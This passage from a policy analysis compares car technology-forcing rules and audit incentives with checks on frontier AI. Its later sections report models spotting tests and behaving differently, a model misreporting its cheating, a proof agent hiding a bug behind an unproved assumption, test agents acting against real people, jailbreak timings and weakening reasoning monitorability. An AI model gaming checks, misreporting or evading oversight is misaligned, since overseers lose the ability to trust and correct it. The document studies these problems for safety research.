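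Miller also feared that the ruling would postpone air bags indefinitely. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, point out that air bags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. The dummy was only part of the reason. The agency had also approved a temporary alternative, an interlock that stopped a car from starting until the people in front fastened their belts. General Motors offered air bags from 1974 to 1976 and sold only about 10,000. Gerard and Lave attribute the different fates of air bags and catalysts to politics and the regulatory process, not to the cost or complexity of the technology. In earlier work they argued that EPA had more credibility because it needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own deadlines. Lee and colleagues object that their account treats the technology as a "black-box", and that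 getting a complex device to work takes years of collaboration between carmakers and suppliers.

The air bag was arguably the more mature of the two controls. General Motors said in 1970 that it was entering production design and would have passive protection on all its 1975 cars. Yet catalysts, which had the better test, were on the road in large numbers more than a decade before air bags. We can't tell from two cases how much the test contributed, but the lack of such a test gave carmakers a legal argument against the air bag rule that they did not have against the exhaust limits.

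The court's strictness probably had a drawback as well. Mashaw and Harfst describe "devastating losses" in court as one reason the safety agency had largely stopped writing rules by the mid-1980s and turned to recalling defective cars. A regulator that has to perfect every test before issuing a rule may decide not to issue one. The ruling interprets a single statute, so drafters of an AI standard are free to side with Miller, but they would then have to say who develops the test and what counts as compliance until it exists.

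### California's electric cars

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) required large carmakers to sell cars with no emissions. The fact sheet *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) gives the required share of sales as 2 percent in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. This requirement was easy to check because a battery-powered car has no exhaust to measure.

The board nevertheless retreated three times in five years. In 1996 it dropped every requirement due before 2003. In 1998 it let extremely clean petrol cars earn partial credit towards the 10 percent requirement. In 2001, WardsAuto's *California eases electric vehicle mandate, but not enough for automakers* (2001) reported that the board had halved the share to 2 percent, apparently conceding that batteries were still too expensive and performed too poorly. CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle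 Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts the reduced requirement at between 4,450 and 15,450 vehicles. The original plan implied about 100,000.

Some supporters of the rule think the regulators lost their nerve. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Will California's second zero-emissions car mandate avoid the failures of the first?* (2022) blames fossil-fuel disinformation and a "lack of official fortitude". This may be partly right, but a tougher board would still have had to get customers to buy electric cars. The exhaust limits made every new car more expensive, and buyers who did not care about clean air could not choose a new model without the equipment. The 1990 rule needed a tenth of buyers to choose an electric car while ordinary cars were still on sale. Carmakers could make up for weak demand by selling electric cars at a loss, which gave them a strong reason to fight the rule.

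Much of the mandate survived. The partial credits rewarded cars that were nearly clean, and Lee and colleagues credit the mandate with encouraging early hybrids. Ten other states adopted the rule, according to Automotive Fleet. A market also developed in which carmakers that fall short buy credits from those with a surplus. Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) says that Tesla has earned more than $10 billion since 2017 selling credits tied to this and other emission rules. In the third quarter of 2025, zero-emission vehicles made up 29.1 percent of new-car purchases in California, according to Daily Bruin (2025).

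California's rule therefore picked the right technology but was about two decades too early. It probably explains only part of the later success, because batteries also improved for reasons unrelated to California. The programme is now in dispute for a different reason, since the federal government moved in 2025 to revoke the state's permission to enforce the latest version.

### What separated success from failure

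These cases suggest five conditions for a successful technology-forcing rule. The table compares the three car rules with the Orange Book's class A1.

| Condition | Exhaust limits (1970) | Air bags (1970) | Electric cars (1990) | Class A1 (1983) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable outcome | Yes: grams per mile | No: the dummy was underspecified | Yes: no exhaust | Partly: evaluators could check a proof of the design, but not how well the product resisted attack |
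| A credible penalty | Mostly: a car over the limit could not go on sale, and long delays needed Congress | Weak: the agency could postpone its own deadline | Weak: the board kept rewriting the rule | No: vendors could sell at a lower class, and buyers often waived their requirements |
| Few firms, with money for research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: large vendors had the money, but most stayed away |
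| A fallback date | Yes: a one-year suspension, with interim limits | Yes: postponement | Yes: repeated amendment | No: there was no deadline to postpone |
| Buyers who cannot go elsewhere | Yes: the limits covered every new car | Not at first: cars with belt interlocks were a legal alternative | No | No |

The electric-car rule set a measurable outcome. The board still weakened the requirement, but, as with the automatic braking rule, it had to do so in public because the outcome was measurable.

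A fallback date can undermine the penalty, because companies that expect the deadline to move may gain more from lobbying than from research. The carmakers who prepared illegal 1978 models bet that Congress would change the law, and it did. EPA's fallback worked better than the others because it replaced a strict limit with a weaker one that carmakers still could not easily meet without a catalyst. The safety agency's fallback let carmakers install a different, simpler device.

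The condition about few, wealthy firms is the least certain, because all three car rules met it and only one succeeded roughly on its original schedule. Having few, wealthy firms may still help, because General Motors, Ford and Chrysler could spread the cost of research over millions of cars, and chemical and glass companies such as Engelhard and Corning could see a large market for catalysts once the law had passed. But a few wealthy firms can also organise opposition more easily than hundreds of small ones. Frontier AI has a similarly small number of large developers, so both effects are possible there.

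A1 did not fully meet any of the five conditions, so its disappointing record is weak evidence against technology-forcing rules in general. No vendor had to reach A1 to stay in business. For most of them it was closer to an incentive than a mandate, and the incentive was weak because the market it opened to them hardly existed.

Five conditions drawn from four cases will fit those cases fairly well, and other examples might suggest a different list. The cases also all began with technology that already worked to some degree, which limits what they can support. This matches the National Research Council's definition of a technology-forcing standard as one that relies on technology already "shown to be feasible on an experimental or pilot-demonstration basis". Engineers had working prototypes of air bags when the agency required them, and electric cars ran well enough in 1990, though not far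 or cheaply. The exhaust rule got large companies to turn promising devices into reliable products for millions of cars. That is encouraging for AI controls that already work on a small scale, but much less so for the SL5 draft's detector, which nobody yet knows how to design.

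## Why does an untestable requirement turn into paperwork?

The exhaust limits worked partly because a laboratory could test whether a car met them. Without such a test, a cost-conscious company has good reason to describe a safeguard instead of building it. Simple arithmetic shows why, and why a bigger fine may not help.

### The firm's choice in numbers

This illustrative model uses invented numbers. A standard requires a control. A firm can build the control at cost *c*, or produce only the paperwork for it at cost *p*. Building it also brings the firm a benefit *b*, such as fewer break-ins. An auditor fails a firm that has only the paperwork with probability *q* and a firm that built the control with probability *r*. A failed audit costs the firm *L*.

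On average, the real control leaves the firm with *b* − *c* − *rL*, and paperwork leaves it with −*p* − *qL*. The firm therefore builds the control only if

*b* + (*q* − *r*)*L* > *c* − *p*

The right side is the extra cost of doing the job properly. On the left, the auditor's power, *q* − *r*, is how much more likely the auditor is to fail a control that exists only on paper than a real one.

Suppose *c* = 10, *p* = 1, *b* = 2 and *L* = 50. The firm builds the control if 2 + 50(*q* − *r*) is more than 9, so the auditor's power, *q* − *r*, must exceed 0.14. An auditor who fails 30 percent of paper controls meets this threshold if they fail 10 percent of real ones, but not if they fail 20 percent.

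If *q* equals *r*, no fine is large enough to move the firm away from paperwork, because a higher fine makes both choices worse by the same amount. If *r* is higher than *q*, a higher fine pushes the firm towards paperwork. An auditor could make *r* higher by distrusting an unfamiliar design but liking a polished document.

An immature control causes a different problem. Even a perfect auditor, who fails every paper control and passes every real one, can't get the firm to spend more than 53 on a real control, because failing the audit would cost less. But the failures would at least be visible.

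### Who would pay for a better test?

Suppose the auditor fails 5 percent of controls, whether they are real or exist only on paper. Paperwork then costs the firm 3.5 on average, and a real control costs it 10.5 after subtracting the benefit, so the firm chooses paperwork. Now suppose a new test catches half of all paper controls and fails real ones no more often than before. Paperwork would cost 26 on average, so the firm would build the real control and pay 10.5. That is 7 more than it paid before, so it would have had reason to spend up to 7 to keep the auditor from adopting the test.

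A competitor that had already built the control pays 10.5 both before and after. It gains only if the test wrongly rejects fewer real controls, or if customers leave rivals that fail it.

The people a break-in would hurt gain the most from the new test. If their expected losses are 30 with a paper control and zero with a real one, the test is worth far more to them than it costs the firm. But if there are 100 customers, each gains only 0.3, which is too little for anyone to fund the research.

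An insurer can pool these interests. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, describes how American insurers set up a joint testing laboratory, later Underwriters' Laboratories, in 1894 because electric lightbulbs were a fire risk. A recent example is Bitsight, a company that scans firms' computers from outside and scores them by counting unpatched servers and other signs of trouble. Insurers use these scores, and Anderson thinks they bring more honesty than most schemes promoted by governments and audit firms. But insurers have this incentive only for losses they cover, so they would probably do less about the theft of an AI model if the victims were the general public.

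Supporters of demanding standards are right that a requirement creates paying customers for compliance tools. But a regulated firm has more reason to buy a tool that makes paperwork cheaper, because it saves money immediately, than one that helps auditors find more problems, which could lose the firm money.

### Assessors who need the business

In the model, *q* and *r* are fixed, but assessors can choose how hard to look. Under ITSEC, a European forerunner of the Common Criteria, vendors arranged their own evaluations. Anderson calls this a "pernicious innovation" because vendors shopped around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. In theory, a laboratory that cut corners could lose its licence, but none ever did. A laboratory that wants repeat business has reason to fail almost nobody, which makes *q* and *r* converge near zero.

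The economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled this kind of shopping in 2006. In their model, a product's owner picks a certifier, the certifier may demand changes, and customers then decide whether to buy. Anderson calls the usual result the "principle of maximum complacency", meaning that owners seek one endorsement and resist improving the product. Competition between certifiers can raise quality when the certifiers care more about users than the owners do, as with campaign groups that certify sustainable goods.

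A certificate can also reduce the firm's own benefit from the real control. Suppose a bank buys a certified device and one customer uses a flaw in it to defraud another. The bank can argue in court that it followed industry standards, so it was not negligent and owes the victim nothing. If the certificate shifts all such losses to other people, *b* falls from 2 to 0 and the auditor needs a power of 0.18 instead of 0.14.

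Voluntary schemes also attract weaker applicants when the certificate is cheap. The researcher Ben Edelman found that websites certified by the Trust-e scheme were more likely than others to try to load malware onto visitors' computers. Weaker sellers wanted the seal, and well-known brands didn't bother to get it.

Anderson is a forceful critic, and some of his chapter's evidence is weaker than it sounds. He reports, for example, that almost all large security breaches happen at firms certified to ISO 27001, a standard for managing security. That proves little unless we know how many large firms without the certificate avoided a breach.

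Changing who pays would not solve everything either. According to Anderson, the US Food and Drug Administration had about half a day of engineering time per medical device and never received the device itself, so its engineers could review only documents. By contrast, Anderson and colleagues had two person-weeks to evaluate a burglar alarm for small shops and houses.

### Following a rule that does not work

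The firm in the model knows whether its control is real, but in practice everyone involved may believe in the paperwork. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditing spread through British public life without much evidence that it worked. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's system for controlling it, and organisations built systems that were easy to examine. Power called such audits rituals of verification. They reassure people, and when one fails, the usual response is to ask for more auditing.

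The same thing happens in computer security. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi quotes the legal scholar David Thaw, who observes that professionals and regulators look at whether a firm follows certain practices, not whether those practices work. Thaw attributes this partly to the difficulty of "proving a negative", since a year without a known break-in may only mean that nobody tried or that nobody noticed.

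Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two failures that people often confuse. A company might promise its staff yearly training on fraudulent emails and never hold it. Or it might hold the training every year with full attendance, but staff click on just as many bad links afterwards. An auditor can catch the first failure by asking for attendance records. More auditing doesn't fix the second, and may entrench the useless training because the company now has a good attendance record to protect.

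An untestable requirement mostly leads to useless compliance work. If nobody can tell whether a detector catches planted data, a developer may buy one, staff it and log every alert in good faith without ever finding out that it doesn't work.

Some companies also evade requirements deliberately. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure let practice drift from policy for different reasons. Some managers did it intentionally, exploiting what outsiders didn't know. In other cases, the gap emerged without a plan as different parts of the company improvised.

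### Ingredient lists for software

Some of this happened under a recent American mandate. In 2020 investigators discovered that spies had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software, which many federal agencies used. An executive order in May 2021 led to two demands on companies that sell software to the government. They had to supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of a program's components, and an attestation, which is a signed form stating that the supplier follows secure development practices.

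The attestation relied mainly on the supplier's word. An SBOM is easier to check, at least in form, because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defined seven minimum fields, including each component's name, version and supplier.

*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) examined SBOMs that the code-hosting site GitHub generated for 10,000 popular projects. None had all seven fields, because GitHub's tool never listed the supplier. Most other fields were complete, but only 29.9 percent of Python projects had a version for every direct dependency (a component the project itself calls on), compared with 98.8 percent of Swift projects.

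Every indirect dependency on the lists, meaning a component that another component needs, had a version number. This was misleading, because when GitHub's tool could not find the version of a direct dependency, it left out everything beneath it. An assessor who counted blank fields would have rated the list higher for omitting those components.

*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six generators on 3,287 projects. All six filled in every field the file formats require. Yet pairs of generators agreed on only 8 to 13 percent of packages on average, depending on the programming language, and the generators got fewer than 20 percent of package licences right. Wang and colleagues call the perfect format scores a "dangerous illusion of completeness". They repeated the tests a year later with newer versions and found the same basic gaps.

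Laziness by toolmakers doesn't fully explain this. In a hand-checked sample of 100 Python projects, about three-quarters of the packages had no explicit version, so the tools often had no reliable version to copy. The rules were also unclear. Bhuiyan and colleagues accept a tool's name as the "author" of an SBOM, so every GitHub SBOM passes. Two of three generators leave the field empty under the stricter reading in *Mind the Gap* (2026).

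These studies tested free tools on open-source code, so they do not show what suppliers sent to federal agencies. A supplier could have corrected its list by hand. But an agency would still have had trouble judging the list, since a second tool would probably have produced a very different one.

The supply of tools is the best evidence that the mandate did some good. GitHub now generates SBOMs automatically, several other generators are free, and 90 percent of the 341 organisations in a Linux Foundation survey were using SBOMs or planning to. The order probably helped, though it did not start the field, since the main file formats are older. SBOMs are also useful beyond compliance because people can match them against databases of known flaws.

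Most of this effort, though, went into producing lists, and much less went into checking whether they were accurate. Wang and colleagues, who built and published a framework for checking the generators, work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, not at a company trying to satisfy the American rules. This is roughly what the model predicts, because a generator cuts the cost of producing both accurate and poor lists, and a supplier has little reason to pay for a tool that exposes errors in its own list.

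On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) withdrew the 2022 memo that required agencies to collect attestations, along with a companion memo. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) criticizes "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and may still use the attestation form or require SBOMs in their contracts. The government had already dropped a plan to add the form to its procurement regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

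The reversal fits the sceptics' prediction but is weak evidence for it, because OMB gives no figures on cost or security and a new administration may drop its predecessor's rules for other reasons. In August 2025 the government's cybersecurity agency had published a draft with more precise fields, including separate entries for an SBOM's author and the tool that made it, but the draft was still unfinished when the obligation ended. *Mind the Gap* describes it as a draft as late as September 2026.

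### What RAND found in other industries

In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at American security regimes in other industries for lessons about AI. They count seven regimes, although their own table lists eight. The table here gives some of the weaknesses they describe.

| Regime | Main check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
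| Health records | At first, mostly self-assessment | When officials began auditing a sample, many organisations lacked basic safeguards |
| Defence contractors' data | At first, the contractor's own attestation | Audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication and poor handling of known flaws |
| Payment cards | Includes automated scans from outside | Some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses got certificates |
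| Cloud services for government | Outside assessment, then official authorisation | Delays led some agencies to use unauthorised services |

The safeguards in the health and defence cases were ordinary ones. Anyone with access can check whether a contractor uses multifactor authentication. Paper compliance can therefore also arise when nobody tests a testable rule, though the problem is harder to fix when the rule is untestable.

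Mitch and colleagues conclude that self-assessment alone is not enough. They also report complaints that detailed rules encourage a "check-the-box" attitude, while flexible ones leave more to the assessor's judgement and are harder to oversee at scale. They could not say which regime produced the best security, because there was too little public data on how well the regulated companies resisted attack.

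They set out four options for AI laboratories: mandatory government standards, security conditions for selling to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and voluntary cooperation with government. They do not choose among them, but suggest that strict government standards may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe. The federal-sales option now needs a new legal basis, because they proposed basing it on the 2022 memo that OMB withdrew.

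Their mandatory scheme would raise the auditor's power in many ways. Inspectors would visit the laboratories, government teams would try to break in, and employees could report false claims confidentially. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million. But one sample requirement is to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching a model's weights. If a government team fails to get in, the auditor still has to guess how a better-funded attacker would do. The proposal also aims only for RAND's Security Levels 3 and 4, below the level the SL5 draft tries to specify.

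### Can paperwork grow into the real thing?

Defenders of early requirements can accept much of this and still reply that producing the paperwork changes the firm. To write the documents, the firm has to hire people who understand the subject, give them a budget and make other departments answer their questions. It is then better prepared to adopt a real control when one becomes available.

In the model, this means that today's paperwork lowers *c*, the cost of the real control, tomorrow. If *c* falls from 10 to 6, the power the auditor must exceed falls from 0.14 to 0.06. If *c* falls below 3, the firm builds the control for its own benefit, even if the auditor can't tell it from paperwork. Templates and software also make paperwork cheaper, but that matters less. With *c* at 10, cutting *p* from 1 to zero raises the required power only from 0.14 to 0.16.

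In András Tilcsik's 2010 case study, a post-Communist government agency adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show and hired people to run it. The new staff believed in the system, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it in earnest. The study offers some direct evidence, but it covers only one agency, and the staff had a method they could apply.

American defence contracting followed a similar course. Contractors' attestations were unreliable, but their contracts already included the security requirements when the 2019 audits exposed the gaps. The Defense Department then required many contractors to pass an independent assessment. It didn't have to write the requirements first, which probably saved time.

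Advice from regulators can help too. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors often act as consultants, explaining how a general rule applies to a particular company and helping it close gaps. This makes the real control easier to implement, but it may make auditors reluctant to fail a plan they helped write.

The health records regime shows the risk of relying on this process. After years of self-assessment, many organisations still lacked basic safeguards, even though the safeguards existed and officials offered guidance. Organisations that get into the habit of writing documents can end up just writing more of them, and some of what vendors wrote for Orange Book evaluators came about this way.

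The reply is more convincing for records that somebody will need later, such as the SL5 draft's log of which detector version screened which data. The log doesn't improve today's detector, but it will be useful once a better one exists. A long description of how the current detector is supposed to work would be of little use by then.

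## Will ways of checking AI mature faster than formal verification did?

A log kept for a future detector is useful only if that detector is built in time. Formal verification took 30 years to go from Nibaldi's 1979 proposal to a proof of a whole kernel's code. Checks on the software and hardware around an AI model will probably mature much faster, because AI can now write the proofs. Checks on the model's own behaviour are progressing less well, and some are becoming less reliable as models improve.

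### What a tester can check in late 2026

The limit on how fast data can leave a facility is the easiest of the SL5 draft's unusual controls to check. A tester sends traffic through the link and measures the speed. Small errors hardly matter. If a cap of one megabit per second lets through 10 percent too much, a thief needs 84 days instead of 93 to copy out a terabyte of weights. The measurement doesn't cover other routes, so an inspector still has to look for undeclared cables and drives that people carry out in their pockets.

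Limits on network access are ordinary engineering too, but organisations sometimes tighten them only after an accident. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given the agents internet access to mimic a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened that access and added live monitoring. By the start of October it could resume most of its testing.

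Hardware attestation lets a chip show what it is and which software it is running. The chip signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and anyone can check the signature almost instantly. Checking that nobody can extract the key is much harder. The security keys in the EUCLEAK case also relied on a built-in secret, and laboratories missed the flaw through about 80 evaluations. An auditor also learns nothing from attestation about chips that the company has not disclosed. Brundage and colleagues consider this completeness problem the worst obstacle to high assurance.

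Testers can measure only how many known attacks a detector of planted content catches. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attempts, and an attacker prepares 500 versions of a poisoned document. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is more than 99 percent. A state attacker with unpublished methods would probably do even better.

Resistance to misuse has a more useful measure, which is the time an expert needs to defeat it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute*, from December 2025, says that the time AISI's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. The figure also covers only the first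 discovery of a jailbreak. Once somebody publishes one, others can copy it in seconds until the developer blocks it.

Nobody has a comparable number for a model's aims. If a developer claims that its model is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own, testers can look for counterexamples, but they have no agreed measurement that would confirm the claim. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future international standard, warns that evaluators cannot turn some requirements into testable criteria. It suggests evaluating such properties anyway, partly with methods from psychology and other social sciences, although these are usually less precise.

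### Proofs in months instead of years

AI systems can now produce new mathematics along with proofs that a computer can check. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, cites a new bound on a long-standing problem about the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers. An AI system found the bound on its own, and there is a version of the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

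AI is well suited to writing proofs because a mistake wastes time and computing power at worst. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that detailed proofs are laborious for people to write but easy for a machine to check. A language model can therefore keep generating candidate proofs while a conventional program rejects the ones that fail.

The same approach now works for operating systems. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of code, somewhat fewer than seL4's. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or some 240 per line of code, but nobody has to read it because a proof checker checks it. The project took 102 days, so even if both authors worked on it full time every day, they verified about 33 lines of code per person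 per day, compared with roughly two for seL4.

In some ways xv6 was the harder system to verify. The National Academies advise that formal methods work best on software designed with proofs in mind, which xv6 was not. The proof also covers the compiled binary, running on a detailed model of the processor, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The Orange Book had placed this kind of evidence well beyond the state of the art in 1982.

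Hickey mainly describes a one-person project using consumer AI subscriptions. In five weeks, Hickey's agents produced a compiler, a program for switching between tasks, and a processor design ready for manufacture. The verification is partial. In the first design Hickey submitted, about 32 percent of the chip's one-bit storage elements came from machine-checked work, and agents wrote the rest without such checks. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that other researchers could repeat the result.

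The agents still needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper, and had to push the agents towards abstractions that kept the proof manageable. When they asked an agent to verify one function in the file system, it changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug the agent had not noticed. This was a form of box-ticking, because the agent satisfied the checker without establishing the property. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a defence that few auditors have, because their tools list every assumption behind the final theorem.

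### What a proof of the software leaves out

The xv6 theorem implies that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. Everyone can agree on what that command should do, but "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" is much harder to define as exactly. Whether an answer about chemistry helps depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they do next.

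The National Academies give the simpler example of a service specified to take a line of input, interpret it and execute it. Engineers could prove that the service does exactly this without asking whether it should. Many AI agents do a similar job.

The xv6 theorem also covers a sandbox, a restricted environment for running unverified programs. The proof guarantees that a program in the sandbox cannot damage the kernel or change any file that it did not already have open. It does not restrict what the program displays, so the program could still trick the user with a fake prompt. Similarly, a proof about an AI agent's sandbox could limit which files the agent changes, but it would not ensure that the agent's advice is honest.

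Even for ordinary software, someone has to choose the right theorem to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not prove that one program cannot leak data to another, which was the main concern of the people who searched for covert channels. They also had to fix an error in the official description of the processor before they could trust a proof based on that description. Hickey accepts that no proof checker can check whether a specification is what people want. Hickey's method therefore starts with a written objective, a critical review of it and an interview, before anyone writes code.

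Some researchers hope to extend proof to AI behaviour by combining a formal safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier, an approach they call "guaranteed safe" AI. The European code's example of quantitative safety guarantees uses much the same wording. Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system. It leaves out finding hazards and checking that the requirements deal with them, which they count among the most difficult and failure-prone steps. NIST considers formal verification of large models "not generally achievable".

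Proofs that are easy to produce will therefore help most with the controls around a model, such as the software that moves data into a secure site or a guard that enforces a spending limit.

### Models that recognise the test

To check the model itself, testers have to rely mainly on watching what it does, and models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use in 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means the model rated every test as more likely to be a test than any real case. In each of the three closed-model families, the newest release scored highest. Several of the models tested have newer successors, which may well score higher.

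Being able to recognise a test is not the same as behaving differently in one. The evidence on behaviour is mixed:

- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote that it suspected a test, 24 percent of its episodes were unsafe, against 39 percent otherwise. The two other open-weight models showed a gap in the same direction.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six of their models handled warnings and restrictions less well in tests than in comparable real work.
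- *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behaviour.

The *SayDo* result may be partly a coincidence, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. But Hsu and Arnesen offer an explanation that could fit all three. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a wrong one changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The model's behavior seems to depend on what it thinks the tester wants. One model in *SayDo* suspected a test and considered refusing to pour a liquid, but then decided that the tester probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it.

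The formula for counting clean trials assumes that behaviour in the trials represents behaviour in use. Here the difference between the two depends on what the model infers about each test, so it can change size or direction from one test to the next. Testers therefore can't measure it once and subtract it, as they could with a constant bias.

A new model can also overturn a finding within days. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post from November 2026, reports the effect of adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With it, the cheating rate fell from 57 to 53 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post saying that models often don't stop cheating when a test is obvious. The new results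 are tentative, as they come from a couple of days' work and the figures cover a single task.

In the same post, peralice at first thought the automatic grader had made a mistake in the few cases it marked as cheating, because the model's account of its work sounded so honest. In fact, the numbers the model described were different from the ones in its code.

Researchers do have ways to respond. EvalDetectBench, for instance, shows test designers which tests are easiest to spot. OpenAI, where Hsu and Arnesen work, has begun to directly track the gap between tests and real use. But developers can make that comparison only after a model is in use, which is too late to help them decide whether to release it.

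### Oversight is getting harder

If tests before release are unreliable, a developer can watch the model in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced AI system reviews what another does and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The monitor can then stop the second system before it causes harm.

In May 2026, AISI warned in a report drawing on 25 expert interviews that this kind of oversight could degrade as AI advances. Its researchers then tracked the properties this oversight relies on while testing models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

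In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. They measured how much models can work out without writing their reasoning down and how well models can control what their written reasoning shows, though they call both measures imperfect. The paper describes monitorability as a core pillar of the company's safety cases, so those cases would need other support if monitorability declined.

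The tools of formal verification were slow and clumsy, but they could improve for decades without becoming less effective, because a program did not become harder to prove correct when another laboratory built a more sophisticated one. Methods for overseeing AI, however, have to improve as AI systems do just to remain as effective as they are now. According to AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are "poorly understood".

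### Evaluations that outlast the model

Blacker spent five years in evaluation. An audit of an AI developer that took even one year would describe models that the company had probably replaced. Because audit findings can go out of date so quickly, Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it relies on, and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

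The standards process is slower still. NIST published its outline in July 2025 and asked for comments by September. In August 2026, its project page still had the outline and not a draft. Once finished, the draft will go to an American committee, which may propose it to an international one. The draft will contain only a general framework, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for a standard to specify technical methods.

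This mismatch affects automated tests much less. A laboratory that has built a good test can run it on a new model the same day, whereas Orange Book evaluators had to study each product's design from scratch. Proofs can also keep up if AI agents repair them after each code change. Expert judgement goes out of date more quickly, and assessors need it most when evaluating a model's aims.

### Which conditions for forcing hold?

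The conditions that helped the exhaust limits succeed hold only partly for frontier AI.

| Condition | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| A measurable outcome | Yes for limits on data leaving a site; partly for resistance to misuse; no for a model's aims |
| A credible penalty | Partly: the European Commission can demand a model's recall, but first has to show that safeguards were not "appropriate"; the SL5 draft is voluntary |
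| Few firms, with money for research | Yes: the drafters of the European code expected 5 to 15 providers |
| A fallback date | Partly: the EU has already postponed other duties under the AI Act, and RAND's lower security levels could serve as interim targets for SL5 |
| Buyers who cannot go elsewhere | Largely yes in Europe, where the duties cover every provider of the most advanced models; no under a voluntary standard |

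The only condition that clearly holds for AI is that the regulated firms are few and wealthy, and the car rules gave the least evidence that this condition matters. It may matter more for AI, though, because the regulated companies own the best models, and *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* notes that only people with access to those models get the full benefit of AI-written proofs. Digital needed proof tools that others had developed with government money, while a frontier developer could use its own models to help verify its security software.

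Developers also have a motive to adopt some controls. Stolen weights would cost them a fortune, so they benefit from a working limit on outgoing data even if no auditor ever checks it. They benefit less from a test that reveals a model's hidden aims, because a bad result could delay a profitable release. OpenAI's researchers published two unflattering studies in November 2026, to the company's credit, but a mandate cannot depend on companies continuing to do that.

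A technology-forcing rule therefore looks reasonable for data limits, chips and verified isolation software, because their outcomes are measurable and engineers have at least prototypes of most of them. A rule that demanded proof of a model's good intentions would start from a weaker position than the air bag rule did, because the safety agency at least had a crash-test dummy for testing air bags.

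### Has testing against standards ever worked?

Computer security began to matter in the 1960s, when several people could first use one machine at the same time. Many experts expected to solve the problem by setting standards and testing whether systems met them. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, concludes that nobody has found a better answer since, but that this one is "at best a partial success". In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 study for Microsoft, he attributes the failures partly to politics and policy, and thinks they may show how AI standards will succeed and fail.

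Bloomfield and Rushby point to aviation's better record and want AI developers to adopt much more of its discipline, starting with an analysis of the hazards in each setting where a model will operate. They criticize the corporate and national safety frameworks they examined for relying on weak methods such as red teaming, and then on adjusting the model itself. They compare relying on such adjustments to having a fox guard a henhouse.

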